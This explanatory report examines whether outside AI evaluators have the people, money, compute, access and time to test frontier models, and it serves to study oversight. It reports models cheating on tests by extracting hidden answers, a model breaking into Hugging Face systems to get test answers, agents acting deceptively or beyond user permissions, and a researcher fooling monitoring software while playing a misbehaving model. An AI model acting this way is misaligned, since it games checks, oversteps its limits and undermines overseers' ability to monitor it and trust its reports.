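# Whether outside evaluators have the money, people and compute to test frontier AI models

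## Who tests frontier AI models from outside, and what a test needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run most evaluations of their own models, but since 2023 a small group of other organisations has also tested many of them, often in the last weeks before release. Some of the results appear in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Others appear in the testers' own reports.

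Outside evaluators are organisations that test models they did not build. They check developers' claims, look for dangers the developers missed and tell governments what new models can do. They don't certify models as safe. The science is still too young for that, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

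How much an evaluator can do depends on its capacity, meaning its staff, specialist knowledge, money and compute. Compute is the computing power that runs the model. Evaluators usually get it as an allowance of tokens, the units of text in which developers measure and price the use of a model.

### Four kinds of evaluator

The best-known nonprofit is METR, in Berkeley, which studies AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its website lists 25 technical staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a large amount of free tokens from them. SecureBio, another nonprofit, studies a narrower subject, the risk that a model could help someone cause harm with biology.

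Among the companies, EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations for clients, and Irregular specialises in testing models' hacking ability. Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model pursuing goals of its own while hiding them), is now a company too. Older accounts class it with the nonprofits because it used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses projects without a legal form of their own. In January 2026 it announced its move to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It now has investors and a commercial tool for monitoring coding agents, though philanthropy still funds part of its research.

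University teams mostly contribute methods and public benchmarks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models built HELM, a suite of tests for language models, and a Princeton team built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents. This work usually starts after a model goes on sale, because it needs little from the developer beyond a paid account.

Governments have their own institutes. AISI began building its team in November 2023 and describes it as one of the largest of its kind. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Biden administration's executive order on AI, Christina Knight told Lawfare. AISI points out that a state institute can also use national security information in its tests.

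These groups are not fully separate. AISI is one of METR's funders, and METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers, describes three roles for outside evaluators: checking a developer's own tests, assessing a model with their own methods, and providing expertise that the developer lacks. These roles need different resources. Reading a developer's documents takes specialists' time and hardly any compute, whereas running new tests takes plenty of both.

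### One test from start to finish

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is a useful example because SecureBio published a timeline. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. The assessment took nineteen days, counting the first and the last.

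**Terms.** Before testing starts, the two sides have to agree on who pays, who chooses the methods and who may publish what. Reaching agreement takes work from senior staff and lawyers, and some calendar time. Under its published standing terms, SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover its costs, takes no funding in other engagements, never lets payment depend on the results, and keeps control of the methods and of its public write-up. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out a general policy of asking for a fair market price.

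**Access.** OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the same underlying model. One had its biological classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, switched off. A "railfree" variant also lacked the model's trained refusals. Others had the full safeguards of the production model. An evaluator needs both extremes, because the railfree model shows what a determined attacker might reach if every protection failed, and the production model shows what the protections stop. This access requires compute, which the developer controls, and security. Access to an unreleased model without safeguards is dangerous, and the Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to prove they can protect it before they get it.

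Evaluators then choose the tasks to give the model. SecureBio used written tests of virology, human pathogens and molecular biology, along with two agentic tasks. In one, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. In the other, it had to get past the screening software that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. A separate benchmark measured how often the model refused hazardous questions and how often it answered harmless ones.

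By late October, SecureBio had already run several of the tests in this battery on earlier models. Without tests prepared in advance, no evaluator could deliver findings four days after getting access. Much of an evaluator's capacity therefore comes from work done long before a given model exists, and that work takes a lot of specialist labor. Someone has to map how a model's help could lead to real harm, write questions that track that path, and find experts to answer the same questions. The experts' scores provide a human baseline, without which a model's score means little. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%.

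Test tasks also become less useful as models improve. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in the spring, the tasks could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR concluded that it would have to develop more hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Replacing old tasks takes labour and can also cost money. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark would require buying details of unpublished software flaws on the exploit market.

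One organisation can build a test and another can run it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four arrangements for building tests: governments alone, governments with contractors, third parties on grants, and the AI companies themselves.

A model's first answer is rarely its best, and **elicitation** is the work of getting it to show its full ability. The usual methods, according to AISI, are rewriting prompts, adjusting settings, giving the model extra training on similar tasks, breaking through safeguards, and building software around the model so that it can use tools or check its own work. Testers must do this on practice tasks kept separate from the real ones, or the score will be too high. Elicitation takes engineers' time and compute, and it has no natural stopping point. AISI admitted that it was a long way from being able to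 say it had found the limit of a model's ability. OpenAI offered SecureBio suggestions for this stage, and SecureBio kept the final say over its methods.

**Running and scoring.** The same model gives different answers on different runs, so SecureBio gave it the virology test at least ten times, and each repetition uses tokens. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark. Evaluators often have a second language model mark open-ended answers using a rubric written by experts, then check its marks against those of human experts.

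Scoring can also require judgement that more compute can't replace. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Skilled staff had to read the records of the runs to find the cheating, and a budget that counts only tokens would leave out their time.

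A test also needs experts to interpret the model's answers. SecureBio's virologists questioned GPT-6.2 Astra by hand, alongside the automated tests. The most important finding was that, with the classifiers off, the first variant refused 2.1% of requests to help get round DNA screening, while earlier OpenAI models had refused them all. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping. A non-specialist might well have scored that as safe behaviour, but SecureBio's experts saw that the method could carry over to a harmful sequence. They reported the problem in their interim findings, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every time.

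The outside test changed the product in this case, which was possible because the interim report arrived more than two weeks before release. I would give that timing a good deal of weight when judging whether a testing window is long enough.

The developer then reviews the draft, which takes calendar time and some negotiation. SecureBio lets developers mark confidential business information for removal but doesn't let them cut unfavourable results. METR had weaker formal protection in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. However, both sides understood the review as a check for secrets, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

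Writing for the public takes staff time and, in biology, one more round of specialist judgement about which details would be dangerous to print. SecureBio posted its summary on 2 December, fifteen days after the release, with a longer technical report. Delay can also leave findings out of date. METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot of the model. By the time they appeared, METR had already published a newer and better-informed assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

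### The pace of releases

What evaluators need depends on how often developers release models. A team that can do all of the above once a year may not be able to do it every month.

OpenAI and Anthropic released at least seven flagship models between 9 June and 17 November 2026, an average of one every 27 days. Three came within 22 days in September. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. METR's summaries of its pre-release tests date Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to 9 June, Mythos 5.1 to 1 September and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, and Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) on 22 September. GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested before release in a single week of April, brings the two companies' total for the year to at least eight.

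Eight is a minimum, because the count leaves out Google, xAI, Meta and every Chinese developer, and treats a family of models as one. GPT-5.6 was three models, all of which OpenAI treated as highly capable in both hacking and biology, but METR's report covers only the largest. A month later, OpenAI put updated versions of two of the three into ChatGPT, while users of its coding tool stayed on the July versions. An evaluator keeping up with these changes would have had to decide whether the July results still applied to the August models.

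AISI sorts its testing into three tiers. Light automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and AISI has low confidence in their results. The standard tier adds manual elicitation and some expert probing, which take another week or two. The most intensive tier takes several weeks and can include an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the AI's help. A model that raised concerns at each tier would occupy a team for a month or more, and at the 2026 pace of releases, the next flagship model would be out by then.

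METR worked on a tight schedule. It published assessments of at least five of the eight releases, which is impressive for a staff of its size. It had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, along with a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). Opus 5.5 came three weeks later, and METR again had ten business days of access. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from the day after the Opus 5.5 summary appeared, so the work on the two models almost certainly overlapped.

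### What is in short supply

People disagree about which resource is scarcest and who should provide more of it. Some think it is skilled people, because few experts know both how to draw out a model's abilities and how a biological or cyber attack would work. Others think the main limits are access and time, which developers control. They want longer testing windows or embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six such evaluators working inside OpenAI for four months. Some argue that governments should hold the testing capacity, since they can use secret information and have no obligations to developers. Others would have developers pay accredited auditors to test their models, much as companies pay for financial audits.

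These views can be combined. For example, fees could pay to train more specialists, and a fully staffed government institute would still need the developer to hand over the model in time.

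## The view that skilled people are the scarcest input

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, thinks outside testing is limited mainly by the number of people who can do it. When Business Insider visited METR's office in July 2026, the organisation had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said that METR could raise the money it needed and would ideally be many times larger, but that there were too few suitable people to hire. Her remarks appear in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Business Insider article.

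Barnes said that money is not short. Her claim is easier to believe because METR, which she founded, depends on donations, so she has a reason to say the opposite.

Governments, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help, and Barnes said it could not do all the work that was needed. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage of people already limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally. Parikh would like the field to have ten times as many people. Some work also arrives without warning. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to help investigate. METR published its report on the incident on 26 August, six days before its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1.

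Planned work takes up most of the available time. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), between March and June the team assessed the risk of catastrophe from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk assessments, ran a survey on the automation of AI research, and published software and several research notes.

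Some of METR's tests were small. In June, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on "a minimal set of tasks" in software, chosen to give a quick answer, and they proved too easy. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the trend, and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that view. METR didn't blame a lack of staff, and a short testing window could explain the small test just as well. But harder tasks would have needed the kind of engineers Barnes says she can't find.

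The shortage of skilled people will matter more if developers give outside evaluators more access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR is "not sufficiently staffed" for that job. METR's size supports this claim. If it divided all 35 of its people among the four companies it assessed in the spring, each company would get fewer than nine, including managers and operations staff, and nobody would be left for other work. Gyges also doubts METR's independence and authority, and hiring more staff would not resolve those doubts.

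### Which skills are scarce

Barnes mainly means machine-learning researchers and engineers. METR has to judge developers' arguments that their models are safe, and these increasingly depend on details of how the developer trained the model and built its safeguards. People who work with frontier models every day follow such details most easily, and most of them work for developers. METR has said it must therefore hire people who might otherwise work at the companies it assesses.

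In early 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR concluded that the researcher would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This mattered because the best models at the time still had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, where a monitor could see it. This work requires someone who can attack a computer system and who also knows what current models can and can't do without writing out their reasoning, and a developer's safety team would want to hire the same person.

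Testing agents also draws on less obvious knowledge. When METR was looking for a research scientist in May 2024, its list of useful extras included cybersecurity, cybercrime, fraud, identity checks, unusual hardware and experience at a frontier developer. Fraud experience is relevant because an agent operating outside its developer's control would have to rent or steal computers and get past the identity checks of banks and cloud companies. Someone who has worked on fraud can tell whether an agent's plan to do so would succeed.

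Specialists in biology and chemistry are scarce because few people have both the scientific knowledge and enough experience with language models to tell whether a model doesn't know something or the tester has prompted it badly. SecureBio's virologists needed both when they questioned GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators compete less with AI companies' pay for these specialists than for machine-learning engineers, because a virologist's other job offers come mostly from universities, drug companies and public laboratories. Cyber specialists are more like machine-learning engineers, in that security firms, governments and AI developers all compete to hire them.

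Some tests also require a government security clearance, because some of the information needed to judge answers about nuclear or chemical weapons is secret. Getting a clearance can take many months, and governments mostly reserve them for their own citizens. Many AI researchers in the United States and Britain are foreign nationals, which further limits the number of people with both AI expertise and a clearance.

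The specialists that evaluators need can't stand in for one another. Ten more machine-learning engineers would help METR a great deal but couldn't tell SecureBio whether a laboratory protocol works. Barnes's evidence comes from one employer hiring one kind of specialist, so it supports her claim much better for that kind than for the others. Specialists in the sciences can also contribute part-time. A virologist can question a model for a week and go back to the laboratory, whereas an engineer who maintains a set of agent tests has to work on them for most of the year.

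### Salaries and equity

METR's job advertisements show how much it has raised its pay to compete. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from METR's hiring pages, and the 2026 figure comes from a copy of an advertisement on the job board Jobera, *Member of Technical Staff* (2026).

| Advertised | Role | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Research scientist | $158,000–$365,000 |
| April 2025 | Machine-learning research engineer or scientist | $158,000–$276,000 |
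| April 2025 | Senior machine-learning research engineer or scientist | $276,000–$420,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 |

The top salary rose by about 20% in the last eleven months of this period. The lowest salary seems to have risen much faster, but the 2026 advertisement has only one grade, and its minimum is close to the senior grade's minimum a year earlier. METR may now pay beginners far more, or it may have aimed this post at experienced people.

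The METR *Careers* page promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" and a generous pension contribution, but METR can't offer equity, a share in the company's ownership. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that apart from equity, its pay was similar to the companies'. The gap can be very large, because a developer's shares may multiply in value while a salary stays roughly the same. A stock market listing like Anthropic's in the autumn of 2026 also lets employees eventually sell their shares. That could keep people in their jobs while they wait for shares promised for later years, or it could make them rich enough to work somewhere that doesn't offer equity.

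Barnes used to put more weight on money. In an earlier appeal for donations, probably from 2025, METR said that its central constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers, but that recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising", especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

The two statements are compatible if donors gave more in between, as they seem to have done. METR credited its hiring in the spring of 2026 to "generous support from donors" and "strong interest from candidates". It recruited researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit, and gave permanent jobs to some of its contractors. The interest from candidates seems slightly at odds with Barnes's complaint only weeks later, but most likely many people apply and few meet METR's standard.

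This makes it hard to take "people, not money" entirely literally. A shortage of engineers at $503,000 would presumably be smaller at $1 million, and a large enough cash bonus could replace some of the missing equity. For METR alone, the shortage therefore depends partly on what it can or will pay. For the field as a whole, Barnes's argument is stronger, because higher pay at METR would mostly move researchers from one employer to another, and donations can't give recent graduates ten years of experience.

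METR's requirements also limit whom it can hire. According to Jobera, the March 2026 job was on-site in Berkeley and open to applicants in the United States. A year earlier, METR had advertised its ordinary research jobs as open to remote workers, although it preferred people to come in. The change may be justified, since unreleased models and developers' secrets are easier to protect in one office, but a good engineer who wants to live in London would probably apply to AISI instead.

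### Moves from developers to METR

Some people move for reasons other than pay. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. Benton thinks politicians are unlikely to slow AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what happens inside them. Working for an outside evaluator is a way to give outsiders that information.

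Others have left for similar reasons. Josh Engels, who had worked on Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) safety team, warned in September that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). Researchers who leave for such reasons are the ones METR has the best chance of hiring without offering equity. More will probably leave if the incidents get worse. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people can control it, so METR has many potential recruits.

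A move like Benton's gives METR someone who knows from experience how a developer does safety work. It also takes a safety researcher away from Anthropic, so the number of people working on safety stays the same. The move helps overall only if that person's work is more useful at METR. Benton's case for working outside is plausible, especially when the developer already has a large safety team and the evaluator employs 35 people. It would be weaker if many safety researchers left at once, because outside evaluators rely on developers' own staff to run most tests and fix what they find.

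Hiring from developers can also create conflicts of interest. Gyges points out that METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An evaluator that hires for recent inside experience will nearly always get people with friends and former colleagues at the companies it tests. Conflict-of-interest rules can keep a researcher off a particular assessment, but in a team this size, each exclusion may leave very few people who could do the work.

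### Where more people could come from

Painter expects the shortage to ease if governments or the industry itself settle on clear rules. He told Business Insider that more employees of AI companies might then be willing to join METR, and that the field could grow very quickly. This seems reasonable, because a researcher deciding whether to give up equity will want to know that developers have to act on the results and that the job will still exist in five years. One bill under discussion in Washington would require large developers to undergo third-party safety audits, and METR might carry out some of them.

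A law like this would create demand for auditors on the day it took effect, but new auditors would arrive only over the following years. Until then, the same few specialists would have more audits to do and could give each one less attention. Painter's forecast also depends on clear rules, which do not exist yet. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote METR's risk report in May, described the present state of AI oversight as messy and hard to predict, according to 金融界. I doubt many people would change careers because of a bill that may not pass.

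A different worry among some people in AI safety is that evaluators take staff from other safety research. They point out that about half of METR's staff had been involved in the field for years before joining, and would probably be doing related work if METR didn't exist. METR's leadership has replied that only two or three of its employees had full-time jobs in technical safety research before METR hired them, and that it tries not to pull people away from other good work.

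Much of this disagreement is about whom to count. The critics count former grantmakers, student organisers and research interns, while METR's figure excludes them. The critics also think that good generalists and communicators are harder to replace than technical researchers, so counting technical researchers doesn't address their concern. Both sides accept that Anthropic has hired far more experienced safety researchers than METR has. At METR's present size, its hiring probably has little effect on other research, but the effect would be harder to dismiss if METR became ten times larger by hiring from the same circles.

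Training new people avoids this problem, and METR already benefits from it. Several of its staff first worked on AI risk as summer fellows or research interns at universities and nonprofits. It hired one person straight after an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in computer science. Fellowships such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a few months, have become a common way into the field. Evaluators can also try people out on smaller jobs. In 2025 METR offered outsiders a bounty for test tasks and said it might consider those who did especially well for full-time roles.

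A fellowship can produce a useful junior engineer fairly quickly, but it can't produce someone with the experience to lead an assessment of a frontier developer, or turn a programmer into a virologist. The people who could train newcomers also run the tests. Even hiring takes up their time, since a candidate at METR may go through a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. An organisation of 35 that tried to double in a year would have to do a lot less testing that year. Training therefore looks like a good way to ease the shortage in 2028, but not in 2026.

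### Whether software can replace people

If people are scarce, evaluators can try to get more out of each one, most simply by sharing tools. AISI released Inspect as open-source software in 2024 to provide the parts that most evaluations have in common. The tester supplies the tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers, and Inspect connects to the model, runs the attempts and keeps the records. METR's platform, Hawk, runs evaluations in the cloud at very large scale. METR released it as open-source software in spring 2026, partly so that others, including at least one government unit, could use it.

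Without such tools, each new evaluator would need engineers to write much the same code. A small university team can now run a test that would once have needed a software department, and two organisations can run the same test and compare results. But the tools mostly replace routine work. People still have to think of the tasks, find experts for the human baseline and read the records of the runs. Even with faster infrastructure, for example, METR would still have had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Hawk also needs engineers, and some of the permanent staff METR added in 2026 had worked on its infrastructure as contractors.

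AI agents could take over more of the work that skilled people do. METR says it already uses free tokens from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In its spring risk assessment, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. Building a test often involves such work. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, a model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. A computer can check whether the copy behaves like the original, so an agent could help build and debug many such tasks with little supervision.

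The same assessment found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Evaluators need strategic judgement to decide what is worth testing, and they have to predict how a dangerous model would try to pass their tests.

In its November update, METR tested whether models could do this part of its work by asking them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The exercise was one of a group of tasks METR added because success in them depends on judgement and a computer can't check it. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is relevant because evaluators increasingly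 use models to mark open-ended answers.

The weakness probably arises because developers improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. A proposed evaluation may look sensible but turn out months later to have measured the wrong thing, so the developer has very little to reward. OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. An evaluator that looked only at scores on checkable tasks would probably overestimate how much of its own work it could hand over to models.

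Still, the November result is weaker evidence against AI than it first seems. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". It is odd that a model could clear the bar without producing anything useful, but perhaps the bar marked a competent proposal, while "useful" meant one that METR would spend staff time on. Many proposals from junior researchers would also fail that stricter standard, so the result would be much easier to interpret alongside the success rate of human newcomers. The judges were also METR's own researchers, who know best what METR needs but have a slight conflict of interest in judging whether a machine can do their job.

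The improvement over one year matters more for planning than the zero does. Another year of similar improvement could give evaluators models that propose tests worth running. However, Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so evaluators may not know when models can do this. Finding out also takes people. Kinniment and colleagues list eleven contributors to the November update, almost a third as many people as METR had on staff in the summer.

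Even a model that designs good evaluations would need supervision. In METR's spring assessment, agents given hard tasks routinely acted deceptively, or went beyond what the user had allowed, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. An agent running an evaluation could likewise skip some of the tests and report that it found no problems. If it belongs to the same family as the model under test, it might also overlook that model's faults. Using another developer's model would reduce this risk, though models from different companies may miss some of the same faults. A skilled person therefore has to check a sample of the work by hand, and the larger the sample, the less labour the evaluator saves.

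Developers benefit from AI help too, usually earlier, because they can use models they haven't released. A heavily redacted METR study in November 2026 suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is right, METR's researchers would have to become about twice as productive just to keep up with one of the companies they test.

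## The view that access and time are the real limit

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to the fact that outside testing is voluntary. Companies choose whether to share an unreleased model, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios in July 2026. An evaluator that complains about a short testing window or publishes a harsh report may not get the next model. If Chan is right, hiring more people at METR would do little to increase its access to models.

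The argument is strongest for time and access, which developers control, and weaker for the cost of benchmarks. A more cooperative developer could help pay for a harder hacking test, but evaluators would still have to buy unpublished software flaws at market prices.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how the need for goodwill affected METR's work. Any company could leave its spring assessment of four developers without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

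In return, the companies gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and no company could veto the public report. METR stands by its conclusions. The concessions seem small for that much access, but readers know about them only because METR chose to list them.

### Short windows and shared connections

Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share one API endpoint, the connection through which their software sends requests to the model. They quickly reached its rate limit, a cap on how much it would process in a given time.

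Testing windows were already short in 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's complaint that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 than the earlier o1. METR expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of o3 (versions saved during development) as well as the final candidates. An evaluator can therefore see a model early and still have too little time to test it. Later in 2025, Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some evaluators had more time with 2026 models. For example, SecureBio had nineteen days with GPT-6.2 Astra and METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, so "days instead of weeks" describes the worst cases.

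A rate limit and a deadline together cap the number of test runs, whatever the evaluator's budget:

runs = (tokens per minute × minutes available) ÷ (number of testers × tokens per run)

Suppose a developer allows one million tokens a minute on an endpoint that four evaluators share equally for five days. The endpoint can process 7.2 billion tokens in that time, or 1.8 billion per evaluator. If one attempt at a long task uses 10 million tokens, each evaluator can make 180 attempts. With 38 tasks, the number METR gave Claude Mythos 5, each evaluator would average fewer than five attempts per task. Ten attempts per task would take more than ten days.

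Five attempts at a task give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the model succeeds half the time, the standard error of that estimate is about 22 percentage points. Rare behaviour is an even bigger problem. If a model sabotages its work once in 200 runs on average, an evaluator with 180 runs has about a 40% chance of never seeing it. A company that ran the same model a million times would get about 5,000 cases.

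A higher rate limit would allow more attempts, but evaluators also need time to learn from them. They read the records, find out why the model failed, fix their setup and try again. If an attempt takes a day and reading the records takes half a day, evaluators can complete three rounds in five days, no matter how many attempts they run in parallel.

Developers have reasons besides secrecy for keeping testing windows short. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer testing takes up developers' staff time and can delay a release. They suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use standard terms, so that negotiation takes up less of the available time.

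### What each level of access reveals

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They match the levels to three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods.

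At the lowest level, AL1, the evaluator has black-box access and very little background information. Black-box access means sending the model requests and reading its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning, which helps show whether a model that fails a task can't do it or is holding back. This access is enough to find many dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, and it can include a version of the model without refusals or filters, like the one SecureBio tested. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

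AL2 adds substantial background information and grey-box access, which is a limited view of the model's internal workings. The evaluator might, for example, see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. One request can then show how close the model came to a different answer, which would otherwise take many requests to estimate. This would partly make up for a tight rate limit on tests with short answers, but would help much less with tasks that take an agent hours. The background information can include the developer's own test results, which show the evaluator what the developer hasn't tested. This level might suit a model much more capable than its predecessor.

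At AL3 the evaluator has comprehensive information and white-box access, so it can examine the model's activations (the values the network computes as it runs) and fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Chan raised the problem that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Activations can help with this because they may contain signs of that recognition that the model's answers don't. Charnock and colleagues reserve AL3 mainly for very large jumps in ability and for cases where the decision to release depends on the results.

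Deeper access is also riskier for the developer. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and an evaluator that works with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls, contracts and secure rooms can probably manage these risks. Finding people who know how to use activations and training records is a harder problem for evaluators. A developer that moved every evaluator to AL3 would worsen the shortage of skilled people.

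### How evaluators moved inside the companies

Even with a long window and full access, testing a finished model would miss much of what can go wrong. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst dangers may appear while a company uses a model internally, before release. Others depend on whether the company's monitors cover all its agents and on how staff respond to a warning. METR had similarly concluded from its spring assessment that, for the risk of misbehaving models, regular assessments of a whole company were much more promising than a check on each model at its release.

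In September 2026 several companies endorsed embedding evaluators. Under Amodei's pledge, which Gyges quotes, embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also spoke in favor of the idea.

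On 18 September more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter on the terms such evaluators would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the company and have full editorial control.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
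- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be time-limited and protect only a few interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be safe if they publish them.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

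When Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture the same day, it acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic's agreement with METR followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team has six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian summary by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms on publication and quotes Anthropic at length. Anthropic's update also says that the company is working with SecureBio and has begun talks with Hugging Face, among others.

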